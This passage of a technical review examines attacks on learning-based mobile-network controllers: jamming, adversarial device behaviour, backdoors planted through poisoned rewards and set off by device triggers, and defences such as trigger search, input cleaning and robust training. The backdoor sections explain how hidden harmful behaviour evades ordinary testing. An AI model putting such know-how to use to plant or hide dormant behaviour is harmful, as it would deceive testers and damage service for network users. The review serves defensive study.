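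The effect would be smaller in a larger network, since the honest users kept more of their reward when there were more of them. The simulated base station also accepts whatever priority a request claims. If the network took the priority from the customer's contract, the attacker would probably lose much of its advantage. Shi and Sagduyu tested a different defense, in which the operator looks for senders that always claim top priority, and found that an attacker that varied its claimed priorities still did considerable harm.

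### Trained jammers and the time to recover

Other researchers have trained outside jammers to attack controllers that learn during operation. Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing*, attack a similar base station, again with 11 resource blocks but with 30 users. After every action, its Q-learning algorithm updates the score of that action:

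new score = old score + α × (reward + γ × best next score - old score)

The learning rate α is 0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The jammer cannot change the state in the controller's table, because the base station itself tracks the free blocks and the requests. But a jammed request fails and earns no reward, so the algorithm lowers the score of an action that was correct.

For example, suppose an action normally earns 3 and, ignoring later rewards, has a score of 3. If the jammer repeatedly makes it fail, the score drops to 2.7, then to 2.43, and after ten failures to 1.05. When the jamming stops, the action has to succeed 25 times before its score is back within 5% of 3. Meanwhile, the controller tends to choose other actions with higher scores, so it may rarely try this one.

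The jammer runs its own Q-learning algorithm. It observes which blocks are free, chooses which ones to jam, and counts failed transmissions by detecting the short messages that devices send the base station when a transmission does not arrive. It does not need to decode these messages. The jamming stops after 10,000 slots, or 2.3 seconds. The table shows how many slots the base station then needed to recover.

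| Blocks jammed at once | Trained jammer | Jammer that maximises immediate damage | Random jammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,038 | 1,035 | 1,197 |
| 2 | 1,191 | 1,060 | 1,233 |
| 3 | 1,548 | 1,028 | 1,170 |
| 4 | 2,086 | 1,207 | 1,180 |
| 5 | 2,038 | 1,365 | 1,202 |

These figures overstate the lasting damage. Shi and colleagues count the base station as recovered when its average reward over the last 1,000 slots returns to normal. Even if the controller recovered instantly, the jammed slots would take about 1,000 slots to drop out of the average. The delay beyond that ranges from almost nothing to about 1,090 slots, or a quarter of a second. In a smaller network with five blocks, the base station recovered from the trained jammer after 990 and 1,100 slots, and the averaging can account for nearly all of that time.

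A quarter of a second is short because the simulated controller makes a decision every 0.23 milliseconds. An xApp that acted every 100 milliseconds would need almost two minutes for the same number of steps. Shi and colleagues also tried suspending the updates when the average reward fell by 10%, which shortened the recovery when the jammer blocked three or more blocks at once.

Continued learning also helped the base station. Its reward kept rising while the jammer that maximises immediate damage was active, because that jammer is predictable and the controller learned to work around it.

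A long attack can also cause a controller to learn a poor policy. Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar (2021) simulate two transmitter-receiver pairs with four channels in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control*. In each slot, every transmitter either picks a channel and one of five power levels or stays silent. A jammer with the same maximum power as the users can block two channels at once. It tries to minimise the users' total data rate, which it overhears, and it occasionally stops jamming to listen for the channels they use.

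The jammer trained for 20,000 slots, compared with 500,000 for the users. It cut their total data rate from 8.4 to less than 1.5 bits per second per hertz, nearly as low as the rate under a hypothetical jammer that always picked the right channels. A random jammer with the same power reduced the rate much less.

When the users started retraining during the attack, their data rate fluctuated and eventually collapsed. With two of the four channels jammed and the others sometimes poor, one user often did best if the other stayed silent. Silence therefore earned high rewards, and the users' neural network learned to choose it far too often. In another run, the researchers stopped the retraining as the collapse began and switched periodically between eight policies they had saved earlier. The data rate then averaged more than 5.

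A jammer also has to consider the victim's learning. In an earlier study of channel access without power control, *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), the jammer alternates between attacking, pausing and retraining. Each cycle is limited in length so that the victim doesn't have time to learn an entirely new policy, which would make the jammer's knowledge useless.

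### Service guarantees during and after jamming

*Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* examines how such a jammer affects an operator's service guarantees. The base station again has 11 resource blocks and serves three slices. The controller uses deep Q-learning, and its reward falls whenever a slice misses its guarantee for data rate or for the share of requests served over the last 20 slots. The jammer, an outside transmitter trained by the same method, can block up to five resource blocks.

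| Slice | Blocks per request | Chance of a request in each slot | Requests the network must serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband | 5 | 60% | 85% |
| Low-latency services | 3 | 40% | 95% |
| Sensors and machines | 1 | 30% | 80% |

Without jamming, all three slices almost always met their guarantees. During the attack, the low-latency and sensor slices missed theirs often and at nearly the same rate, while broadband suffered little. The jammer can block either broadband alone or the other two slices together, and it favored the second option because that causes more failures. Based on the numbers in the table, if the base station serves every request, blocking the two slices causes 0.7 failures per slot on average, compared with 0.6 for blocking broadband.

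The guarantees amplify the damage. The low-latency slice makes about eight requests in 20 slots, so a single failure lowers the share served to 87.5%, below the required 95%. Broadband makes about 12 and can still meet its guarantee after one failure.

After the jamming stopped, the broadband slice recovered faster than the other two. The controller's reward eventually returned to the level of a controller that had never been attacked. Recovery took time partly because, under the guarantees, a failure counts against a slice for 20 slots.

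Most of the missed guarantees probably came from the jamming itself rather than from misleading the controller. The three slices together need nine blocks and the base station has 11, so it can serve all of them in every slot without having to choose between them. The jammed transmissions would have failed under a fixed rule as well.

### Ordinary behaviour as an attack

An attacker may be able to mislead a learned policy through its behaviour alone, without falsifying or jamming anything. Gleave and colleagues trained simulated robots to defeat other robots in this way, and call the attacker's learned behaviour an adversarial policy. In one game, a runner has to cross a line while a blocker tries to stop it. A normally trained blocker won 47% of the time, and the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker fell and stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner, which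 could see these positions, lost control of its own movements.

When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker. This confirms that the attack worked through what the runner observed and not through physical obstruction. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved randomly or lay still won less than 1% of games. Hiding the position is not a general defence, because it raised the win rate of normal blockers from 47% to 78%.

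Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker protected it from that blocker, but the researchers could then train a new blocker that beat it. The new blocker relied more on physically getting in the way, which suggests that repeated training might gradually remove the runner's stranger weaknesses.

The equivalent in a mobile network would be a phone that reports honestly but moves, connects and uses data in a pattern that leads the controller into bad decisions. As with the staged conditions described earlier, checking the accuracy of its reports would not help. A phone would probably have less influence than the blocker, though, because it is one of many, while the blocker was the runner's only opponent and made up a large part of what the runner observed. In the Intel connection manager, one changed report shifted a cell's capacity total by only about 2%.

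The attackers in the study by Peng and colleagues more closely resemble a malicious phone, because they take no part in the victims' task and affect them only through the shared environment. They lowered the victims' success rate by 87 to 96% in four StarCraft scenarios, by 80% on a simulated highway and by 40% at an intersection. The attack was more effective with more attackers, which suggests that a group of phones would do more damage than one.

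Nobody appears to have tested adversarial policies with user devices against a controller for cell association or power. The closest experiment targets a model in the core network that predicts where devices will go so that the network can prepare resources. Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks*, place devices with the same cloned identity at different sites and let them connect in turn. To the network, this looks like one device jumping back and forth, sometimes faster than anyone could travel. The researchers designed these patterns by hand, without training an attacker.

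In a simulation with 10,000 subscribers, 100 such devices reduced the model's accuracy from 75% to 40%. Predictions for honest users did not necessarily get worse. The cloned devices could account for the whole drop if the accuracy figure includes them, the model never predicted their jumps correctly, and they produced 47% of all connection events.

Al Atiiq and colleagues are more concerned about the retraining that may follow. A sharp fall in accuracy looks like a change in how customers move, and operators usually respond by retraining the model on recent data. That data would include the false movements, so the retrained model could make worse predictions for honest users.

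## Faults planted in training and triggered by device behaviour

The attacks described so far exploit accidental weaknesses in a policy. Someone who can interfere with the policy's training can instead plant a backdoor, which is a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger pattern appears. An attacker who knows the trigger needs only a device that can produce it, and does not have to compute gradients or use trial and error.

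### How a policy learns a second behaviour

Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded actions more likely, so an attacker can teach a second behaviour by altering rewards. Suppose a controller normally receives a reward of 1 for keeping a user connected and 0 for dropping the user. The attacker adds the trigger to some training observations and swaps the rewards for those observations, so that dropping the user earns 1. The neural network learns to drop users when the trigger is present and keep them connected otherwise. Both behaviours earn the maximum reward, so the training looks successful.

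Ordinary tests run the policy under normal conditions and measure its average reward, which a dormant backdoor barely affects. Testers are also unlikely to produce the trigger by chance. If it consists of ten steps with five possible values each, there are 5^10 (about 9.8 million) possible sequences. Inspecting the weights doesn't help much, because a neural network contains no readable if-then rule.

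Early backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning mostly required the attacker to edit the policy's observations. Wang, Javed and colleagues (*BACKDOORL*, 2021) instead used another agent's behaviour as the trigger. They simulated two-player games between robots and assumed that a malicious developer trains one player's policy and supplies it to an unsuspecting user. The method, BackdooRL, has three steps.

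1. The developer trains a policy to lose quickly, by reversing the sign of its reward and adding a penalty for every step the game lasts.
2. A short program combines this policy with a normal one and switches to the losing policy when the opponent performs the trigger. This combination works perfectly, but anyone who read the program would notice the switch.
3. The developer records games played by the combined policy, some with the trigger and some without, and trains a single neural network to imitate the recordings. The recordings don't include the program's internal signal that the trigger has occurred, so the network has to recognise the trigger from what it observes.

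The network is an LSTM, so its memory can keep it losing after the opponent returns to normal play. This memory fades, so the losing policy has to lose quickly. In the main experiments, the trigger was the opponent standing still for a while. The table shows how often the victim won.

| Game | Clean policy | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged robots) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% |
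| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

In three of the four games, a tester would have struggled to tell the dormant backdoored policy from a clean one. The damage was less uniform than it appears from the win rates. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, the trigger raised the share of ties from under 1% to 69%, and the victim lost less often.

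Wang and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor by training the victim on another 1,000 normal games. Its win rate when the trigger was used rose by 7 to 15 percentage points in three games and fell by 5 in the fourth, and further training changed little. They suspect that normal games hardly ever contain the trigger, so the network has no chance to unlearn its response.

### Searching for the trigger

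*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a method for finding such triggers without access to the policy's weights. It freezes the suspect policy and trains an opponent against it, using the suspect's reward with the sign reversed. The opponent acts for 10 steps against humanoids or 40 against four-legged robots, then stands still for another 50 while the suspect's rewards add up, because a triggered policy takes some time to fail visibly.

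A single search often missed the trigger. In the hardest cases, PolicyCleanse found a trigger from only 12% of random starting conditions for four-legged robots and 37% for humanoids. But the searches found no triggers in clean policies, so one success was enough to identify a backdoor. Guo and colleagues ran many searches in parallel and correctly classified every policy they tested, 50 backdoored and 50 clean for each game and robot type. They acknowledge that an attacker could design a backdoor to make PolicyCleanse less effective, though they expect such a backdoor to be weaker and easier to notice.

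Chen and colleagues applied both the attack and this kind of search to a mobile network. To study Plan2Cleanse, a newer defence, they trained ten backdoored policies in mobile-env, each on 2,000 clean and 500 poisoned episodes. A hostile user device takes the place of the opponent and sends the controller a series of physical-layer measurements. A particular sequence of these measurements triggers the controller to disrupt the connection of an honest device whose signal had been stable. The paper describes the controller as handling both cell association and power allocation, but its test for a working trigger measures only whether the honest device's connection gets worse.

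Plan2Cleanse lets the defender play the hostile device in a simulator. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that explores possible sequences of moves as the branches of a tree. Here a move is a set of measurements from the hostile device, and the search looks for the sequence with the highest score:

score = -(r1 + γ × r2 + γ² × r3 + ...)

The r values are the controller's rewards at successive steps, and γ is the discount factor. A sequence that harms the controller's performance therefore receives a high score. The search repeats the following steps.

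1. Starting from the current state, it follows the tree to a point where it can add a new branch.
2. It picks a new set of measurements. With a fixed probability it picks from the whole permitted range, and otherwise from the area around the most harmful measurements so far.
3. It simulates the controller's response and the following steps.
4. It passes the result back up the tree. Each branch keeps the highest score found below it.

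At the end, the defender replays the most harmful sequences to check that they reliably set off the bad behaviour.

The area in step 2 contains all values that are closer to the best one than to any other value already tried. Suppose the search has tried readings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.5 did the most harm. The next reading comes from between 0.35 and 0.7, the midpoints between 0.5 and its neighbours. As the search adds readings there, the area shrinks and the search becomes more precise. Step 4 keeps the highest score, not the average, so that many harmless sequences don't hide a single harmful one.

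Chen and colleagues ran each method from 500 random seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table gives the share of seeds that led to a working trigger in mobile-env.

| How often the trigger sets off the backdoor | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

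Plan2Cleanse had its largest advantage with backdoors that rarely respond, but these are the least useful to an attacker. A defender can also run several searches. If these were independent, three Plan2Cleanse searches would find a rarely responding backdoor 98% of the time, while PolicyCleanse would need about 31 for the same rate. But detection rates varied widely around their averages, so some backdoors would probably go undetected after many searches. Neither the clean policies nor the backdoored policies without a trigger caused a false alarm.

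Distance from the base station also affected detection. When devices were far away and could reach less than 0.5 GB/s, Plan2Cleanse found triggers from 72% of seeds and PolicyCleanse from 40%. Close to the station, strong signals masked the effect of the trigger, so detection was harder and the two methods did about equally well.

The sequences Plan2Cleanse found resembled the planted triggers but did not match them exactly. In mobile-env, they were on average about 30% closer to the planted trigger than sequences from clean runs were. A backdoor therefore seems to respond to a range of similar patterns. This makes the backdoor easier for a defender to find, but it also means the attacker need not reproduce the trigger exactly.

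In the robot games, Plan2Cleanse found triggers from 99.7% of seeds for humanoids, compared with 60.9% for PolicyCleanse, and from 94.6% of seeds for four-legged robots, compared with 59.5%. Random search did almost as well as PolicyCleanse with four-legged robots (58.6%), so that game is not a very demanding test.

### Replacing the compromised action

PolicyCleanse repairs a backdoored policy by correcting its actions in recorded failures and retraining it on the corrected data. Retraining requires access to the weights, which an operator that buys a sealed xApp may not have. Plan2Cleanse overrides the policy's actions during operation without changing the policy.

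The defender stores the dangerous areas found by the search and checks whether each new set of measurements from the suspect device falls inside one. If it does, the defender simulates the policy's intended action and several random variations of it. After the first few steps of each simulation, the policy makes the remaining decisions. The controller then carries out the action with the highest predicted return. If the measurements fall outside the stored areas, the policy runs unchanged.

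With a clean policy, the average data rate in mobile-env was 12.1 GB/s. Plan2Cleanse kept it above 11.5 GB/s during attacks on policies that responded sometimes or rarely, a loss of less than 5%. PolicyCleanse recovered less. These rates are far higher than a real phone receives, so only the ratio is meaningful. The result for rarely responding policies may be good partly because the backdoor did little damage.

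In the humanoid game, replanning raised the win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, higher than the clean policy's 47.0%. Planning ahead evidently improved the policy's play in general as well as countering the backdoor. With four-legged robots, Plan2Cleanse reached 31.3%, less than PolicyCleanse's 40.3%.

Each override in mobile-env took about 50 simulated steps and 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer, which is fast enough for most xApps but too slow for the fastest ones. The override also requires a simulator that matches the network's current state reasonably well. The main limitation is that it detects only triggers that the search has found, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no search of this kind can cover every sequence.

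### Cleaning the controller's input

Another approach is to remove the trigger from the measurements before the controller receives them. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, tested this on a simulated xApp that takes 160 numbers as input, eight measurements from each of the last 20 time steps. The measurements are RSRP, signal-to-noise ratio and, for each direction of traffic, the data rate, the error rate and an index of the transmission format. The xApp has two actions, a normal one and one that degrades service. The researchers planted backdoors using four published methods.

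| Method | When the attacker intervenes | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | While the policy gathers experience | Adds the trigger to every step of half the episodes, with a bonus for the harmful action and an equal penalty for the normal one |
| BadRL | While the policy gathers experience | Does this only at the steps where the harmful action would normally cost the most |
| SleeperNets | After an episode, in the stored data | Adds the trigger to one continuous stretch and rewrites the rewards |
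| Q-Incept | In the store of past experience | Inserts invented experiences in which the harmful action follows the trigger and earns a good reward |

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier attacks rely on rewards far outside the natural range and fail if the training system enforces the proper limits. Q-Incept comes from their work, and the version in ORAN-DEFEND keeps the invented rewards between -1 and 1, the range of genuine ones, so a range check would not stop it.

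ORAN-DEFEND relies on the fact that radio measurements tend to change together. For example, a weaker signal usually means a lower data rate. From trusted recordings without triggers, the method calculates the 20 directions in which the 160 numbers vary most, using singular value decomposition. These directions span what the paper calls the safe subspace. During operation, the method replaces each observation with the nearest point in that subspace:

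cleaned = mean + projection of (observation - mean)

The distance between the original and the cleaned observation triggers an alarm when it exceeds the 99th percentile of the distances for clean observations, so about 1% of clean observations also trigger it. An xApp that made ten decisions per second would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

For example, suppose signal quality and data rate are scaled so that they are normally equal, as in (2, 2). A trigger that raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1 produces (3, 1). The projection moves this to the nearest point with equal values, (2, 2), which removes the trigger completely. A trigger that lowers both by 1 produces (1, 1), which looks like ordinary poor reception, and the projection leaves it unchanged.

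In the main experiment, cleaning recovered all the return lost to each of the four attacks. But those triggers were designed to lie entirely outside the safe subspace, and the projection removes everything outside it. A later test used triggers without this restriction, which lower the data rates and transmission formats and raise the error rates.

| Method | Share of the trigger outside the safe subspace | Loss recovered |
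|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% |

Another comparison in the paper gives only 7.5% for SleeperNets. For the three attacks that still worked after the projection, the alarm also did little better than guessing. The recordings used to calculate the subspace have to be clean. When 10% of them contained triggers, recovery from BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero.

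Uddin and colleagues got much better results with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an observation and reconstructs it. They trained it only on clean observations, and it recovered 94 to 100% of the loss from all four attacks. A separate classifier detected every trigger perfectly, but it learned from labelled examples of those triggers, which an operator would not have.

All these recovery figures come from an easy test. The researchers deduct a fixed penalty whenever the xApp chooses the harmful action. With a penalty of 0.12, an episode of 50 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, choosing it every time lowers the return by 0.12 × 39.5, or about 4.7, which is almost the entire reported loss. When they set the penalty to zero, the return under attack was only -0.16. The scores therefore mainly count harmful actions and measure little of the damage to users. Because the normal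 action is always the better one, a filter that turned every observation into a typical healthy one would also score perfectly, but it would hide poor reception, which a controller must detect to choose between cells.

The method also comes with a mathematical guarantee, adapted from earlier work by Bharti and colleagues. If the trigger lies outside the safe subspace, the loss in return is at most

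L / (1 - γ)² × √(discarded variance) + sampling error

L measures how strongly the policy reacts to changes in its input. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 10,000 × L. Even when the researchers kept 80 directions, the discarded variance was 0.69, so the first term is about 8,300 × L. The theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which limits the return to 100. If L is above about 0.012, the guarantee allows a larger loss than is possible.

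### Watching the neurons

Two years earlier, *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) described a trigger that defeated the original subspace method in the video game Breakout. The trigger was a missing tile in the wall, which looks natural although the game's rules make it practically impossible. Such triggers are called in-distribution because they resemble the data the policy normally receives. In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) also focused on these triggers and built backdoored policies in four environments for testing defences.

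Vyas and colleagues proposed detecting triggers from neuron activity inside the network instead. In a grid world with lava, they trained a policy that steers the agent into the lava when certain lava squares form a cross. They recorded the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and set a normal range for each neuron. Their detectors flag an episode if too many values fall outside these ranges. The best detector caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without.

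That detector was the best of 720 combinations of range and threshold, and choosing it required episodes that contained the trigger, so an operator who doesn't know the trigger would probably get somewhat worse results. If one episode in 1,000 contained a trigger, about 97% of the alarms would be false. Unlike Plan2Cleanse and ORAN-DEFEND, the method also needs access to the inside of the neural network, which the vendor of a sealed xApp may refuse to give.

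### How an attacker could reach the training

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to supply the policy. Uddin and colleagues describe a growing market in pretrained xApps, since many operators cannot afford to train their own. They also report that *How to Poison an xApp* (Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated on a real O-RAN testbed that backdoors are feasible. Even an honest vendor's xApp could contain a backdoor, because a malicious employee or an intruder could alter the training environment or the rewards.

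Checking the training data does not catch every planted fault. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues) presents one attack that works through a component of the training software and another that changes the weights of a finished policy without any data. An operator would also have to verify the software and check that nobody has modified the policy since training.

Planting a backdoor would be much harder with a phone alone. If the network retrains its controller on recorded data, the phone's reports can put the trigger into the observations. But all four methods in ORAN-DEFEND also alter or invent rewards, which the network records itself. The phone could influence these only indirectly, through the service that it and its neighbours appear to receive. It would also supply very little of the data, whereas a fifth of the episodes were poisoned in the mobile-env experiments.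 BackdooRL was already much weaker at a tenth, when the victim still won 44% of its games in Run to Goal with four-legged robots. It is therefore more plausible that someone plants the backdoor during development and an accomplice triggers it later with a phone.

### Whether a real device could produce the trigger

Chen and colleagues worked entirely in simulators, and Uddin and colleagues added their triggers to recorded data. In ORAN-DEFEND, the attacker writes the trigger into the measurements on their way to the xApp, which requires access inside the network. A phone reports its own RSRP and channel quality, but the base station measures the uplink data rate and error rate. The phone can still shift several of these figures in the direction the attacker wants, for instance by moving to a spot with poor reception. The figures would then change together, as they do for honest phones, so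 the trigger would lie mostly inside the safe subspace, where projection does not remove it.

The trigger in mobile-env is closer to what a phone can do, because it consists of one device's measurements. A modified modem can report any values the attacker chooses, but they may not reach the controller as sent. In mobile-env, the policy receives a reading from every device at every step. A real network may receive reports at irregular times, combine them with others or average them first.

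Averaging alone can suppress a fast pattern. Suppose the trigger is a series of reports that alternate between 6 dB too high and 6 dB too low. If each new report has a weight of one half, the controller's estimate soon alternates between 2 dB too high and 2 dB too low. With a weight of one eighth, the swing shrinks to 0.4 dB in each direction, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

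An attacker who knows about the averaging can choose a slower trigger, such as a signal that weakens over several seconds and then recovers. BackdooRL cites an earlier attack of this type on a road traffic control system, in which a single car sets off the backdoor by speeding up or slowing down. But slow patterns also occur in honest use. If the trigger resembled the signal of a phone whose owner walks through a doorway, ordinary customers would set it off, and the operator might discover the backdoor during testing.

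## Training policies to tolerate false measurements

Developers can train a policy so that moderate errors in its measurements rarely change its decisions. The main methods come from general research on reinforcement learning and assume that the attacker changes what the controller observes but not the wireless network itself.

This assumption fits a phone that sends false reports. If the phone reports a neighbouring cell as 15 dB stronger than it is, the radio path to that cell does not change, and the resulting data rates depend on the real path and the controller's decision. The assumption also fits the jamming attacks on Intel's connection manager, which distort the RSRP readings. *Enhancing O-RAN Security* assumes that the jammer does not affect the channels that carry data. The assumption does not fit a phone whose owner actually changes its reception, movement or traffic.

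### The state-adversarial model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, turned this assumption into a mathematical model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a state s, a policy π that picks an action, and a rule p that gives the next state. The new model adds an attacker ν, who replaces the state that the policy sees with a false one, ν(s):

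action ~ π(· | ν(s))

next state ~ p(· | s, action)

The policy acts on the false state, but the network's next state depends on the true state, s. The attacker can choose the false state only from B(s), the set of permitted false versions of s. In the Intel experiments, B(s) contains every combination of RSRP values in which each value is within a fixed number of decibels of its true value.

For a fixed policy, the strongest attacker produces the values

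V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of the expected (reward + γ × V(next state))

Here V(s) is the expected return from state s under attack, ŝ is the false state, and γ is the discount factor. Because the formula includes the next state's value, the strongest attacker may do little damage now so that it can do more later.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with three states and two actions, where the right action in each state gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, the best ordinary policy has a return of 100. An attacker who can make any state look like any other can make this policy take the wrong action every time, reducing its return to 0. A policy that acts at random has a return of 50 with or without the attacker, because its actions don't depend on the observed state. A policy that tolerates false observations can therefore perform worse when there is no attack. The example also shows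 that there may be no policy that is best in every state under attack.

They also proved a limit on the damage:

largest loss ≤ α × largest D(s, ŝ)

α = 2 × (1 + γ/(1 - γ)²) × largest reward

D measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between the true and the false state, from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, but the return cannot exceed 100, so the limit is informative only if D stays below about 0.005. For a controller that always picks the highest-scoring action, D is either 0 or 1, so the theorem either rules out any loss or gives a limit too large to be useful. In practice, the theorem is useful as a guide for training the policy to make the same choice for the true state and every permitted false state.

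### A penalty for decisions that change

Zhang and colleagues turn this goal into a policy regulariser, a penalty that they add to the ordinary training loss. For deep Q-learning, the method used in Intel's connection manager, the penalty is

penalty = sum over s of max(G(s), -c)

G(s) = max over ŝ in B(s) of (highest Q(ŝ, a) for any a other than a* - Q(ŝ, a*))

The terms have the following meanings.

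- a* is the action with the highest score when the neural network receives the true state s.
- Q(ŝ, a) is the score of action a when the network receives the false state ŝ.
- The difference in brackets is the lead of the best rival action over a*. A positive difference means that the false state changes the decision.
- The maximum over ŝ picks the most harmful false state in the permitted set.
- The constant c is a safety margin. Once a* leads by at least c even in the worst case, a larger lead no longer lowers the penalty.
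- The sum covers the states in the current batch of training data.

Suppose cell A scores 2.0 and cell B 1.9 with true readings, but the worst permitted false readings give A 1.8 and B 2.1. G is then 2.1 - 1.8 = 0.3, and training changes the weights to reduce it. If A later scores 1.9 and B 1.3 in the worst case, G is 1.3 - 1.9 = -0.6. With c = 0.5, the penalty is -0.5, and separating the two scores further would not lower it. The developer can calculate these values because a simulator supplies the true readings, which the controller will not have in operation.

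Finding the worst false state is the hard part. The developer can search for it with PGD, the step-by-step method that attackers use, but PGD can miss it. The developer can instead enclose the neural network's output between straight lines, as Le and colleagues did to attack a scheduler. This gives an upper limit on G. If the limit is below zero, no permitted false state can change the decision, and the developer has a certificate of this.

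### Results in games and simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues first compared training methods in Atari games, where the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. The table gives the average score without an attack and under a PGD attack.

| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21 → -21 | 34 → 0 | 1,308 → 56 |
| Attacks on half of the training frames | 10 → -21 | 25 → 0 | 1,126 → 9 |
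| Penalty, worst case from PGD | 21 → 21 | 34 → 24 | 1,245 → 1,006 |
| Penalty, worst case from straight-line limits | 21 → 21 | 30 → 30 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

Adversarial training, the second row of the table, made the results worse. It also failed in simulated robots. A one-legged robot called Hopper scored 3,168 after ordinary training but only 174 after training with attacks on half of its steps, even without attacks during the test. This is probably because a policy has trouble learning which actions earn high rewards when its observations are often wrong from the start of training.

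The straight-line limits certified every action in Pong and Freeway, 98% in BankHeist and 48% in RoadRunner. The policies trained with PGD received no certificates in any game, even Pong, where the attack did not affect the score. A policy can evidently withstand the attacks researchers try without any proof that it withstands every possible attack.

The penalty also failed to prevent a good deal of damage in harder tasks. Under the strongest attack on Hopper, the penalised policies scored between 1,224 and 1,403, compared with 733 for the ordinary policy. Without an attack, the penalised policies had scored over 3,500. The choice of attack affects how robust a policy appears. The ordinary Hopper policy scored 2,915 under random changes and 1,799 under an established gradient attack, but one of the new attacks in the same paper cut its score to 779.

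In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang and Chen (2021) trained the attacker by reinforcement learning and found it much stronger than earlier attacks. They then alternated between training the policy and training the attacker, which made the policy more robust. LSTM policies, which have memory, could be more robust still. Memory might also help against a phone that falsifies its measurements a little more with each report. The 2020 analysis doesn't cover such a phone, because it assumes that the false state depends only on the current true state.

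### Two defences for the connection manager

The Intel researchers tried both approaches on their connection manager. For adversarial training, they first trained the neural network normally on simulated layouts. They then attacked its measurements with PGD, recorded the resulting decisions and rewards, and fine-tuned the network on them. They varied the permitted change in decibels so that training would include attacks of different sizes. For regularised training, they added the penalty of Zhang and colleagues to the loss and used PGD to find the worst RSRP values at each training step.

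Under attack, both defences raised the coverage rate about 15% above the undefended xApp's. On the scale used earlier, where the strongest-cell rule scores 100 without an attack, the undefended xApp fell from 154 to about 134 when the attacker could change every reading by 9 dB. A 15% gain would bring that back to about 154. The worst attack on measurements cut the score by 25%, to about 116, and a 15% gain would raise that to 133.

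The two methods differed when the attack was large. When readings changed by up to 21 dB, a factor of 126 in power, the fine-tuned xApp did no better than the undefended one, while the regularised xApp kept its advantage. The difference may come from how the methods train the network. Fine-tuning uses attacks computed in advance, so the new weights may have weaknesses that those attacks did not exploit. Regularised training searches for the worst readings at each step, using the current weights, and directly penalises any change in the decision. Fine-tuning also relies on the reward to identify bad decisions, but the rewards for two acceptable cells can differ only slightly.

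Fine-tuning nevertheless worked far better here than adversarial training did in the games, probably because the Intel network had already learned its task before the attacks began. Researchers are still developing adversarial training, and Chakma and Choi proposed a version for their handover controller in 2026.

The regularised xApp also did better than the undefended one when the attacker could change the readings of only some devices, each by up to 20 dB. This would be expected, because a set B(s) that allows changes to all 50 devices also includes every case in which only some of them change. The training therefore also covers a single malicious device whose false readings stay within the limit. The researchers did not run this test on the fine-tuned xApp.

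*Enhancing O-RAN Security* describes the regularised model as having guarantees on its performance loss, but its experiments do not establish a useful guarantee. The researchers used PGD to search for the worst case, so they may have missed more damaging readings. In the Atari games, the PGD-trained policies received no certificates. The test attacks also used PGD, so the xApp was tested against the kind of attack it was trained on. A trained attacker like Zhang and Chen's could well do more damage.

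### Cleaning reported positions

An operator can put a second neural network in front of a controller to correct its inputs, instead of retraining the controller. *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* applied this defense in 2022 to neural networks that divide power according to the devices' positions. The second network is a denoising autoencoder, which reconstructs a corrected version of its input.

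The researchers trained the autoencoder in three steps.

1. They took the true positions from the power network's training data and used PGD to find shifts that raise the total power.
2. They trained the autoencoder to turn the shifted positions back into the true ones.
3. They included the unshifted positions in the same training, with themselves as the correct answer, so that the autoencoder would leave honest inputs alone.

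The tests used PGD and FGSM attacks, with both maximal-ratio and M-MMSE precoding. In one scenario, the attacker knows the power network but not the autoencoder; in the other, it knows neither and computes the shifts on a substitute model. According to the paper, the autoencoder reduced the effect of the attacks in both scenarios, did better than earlier defences and kept the allocation accurate without an attack. The power network needed no retraining.

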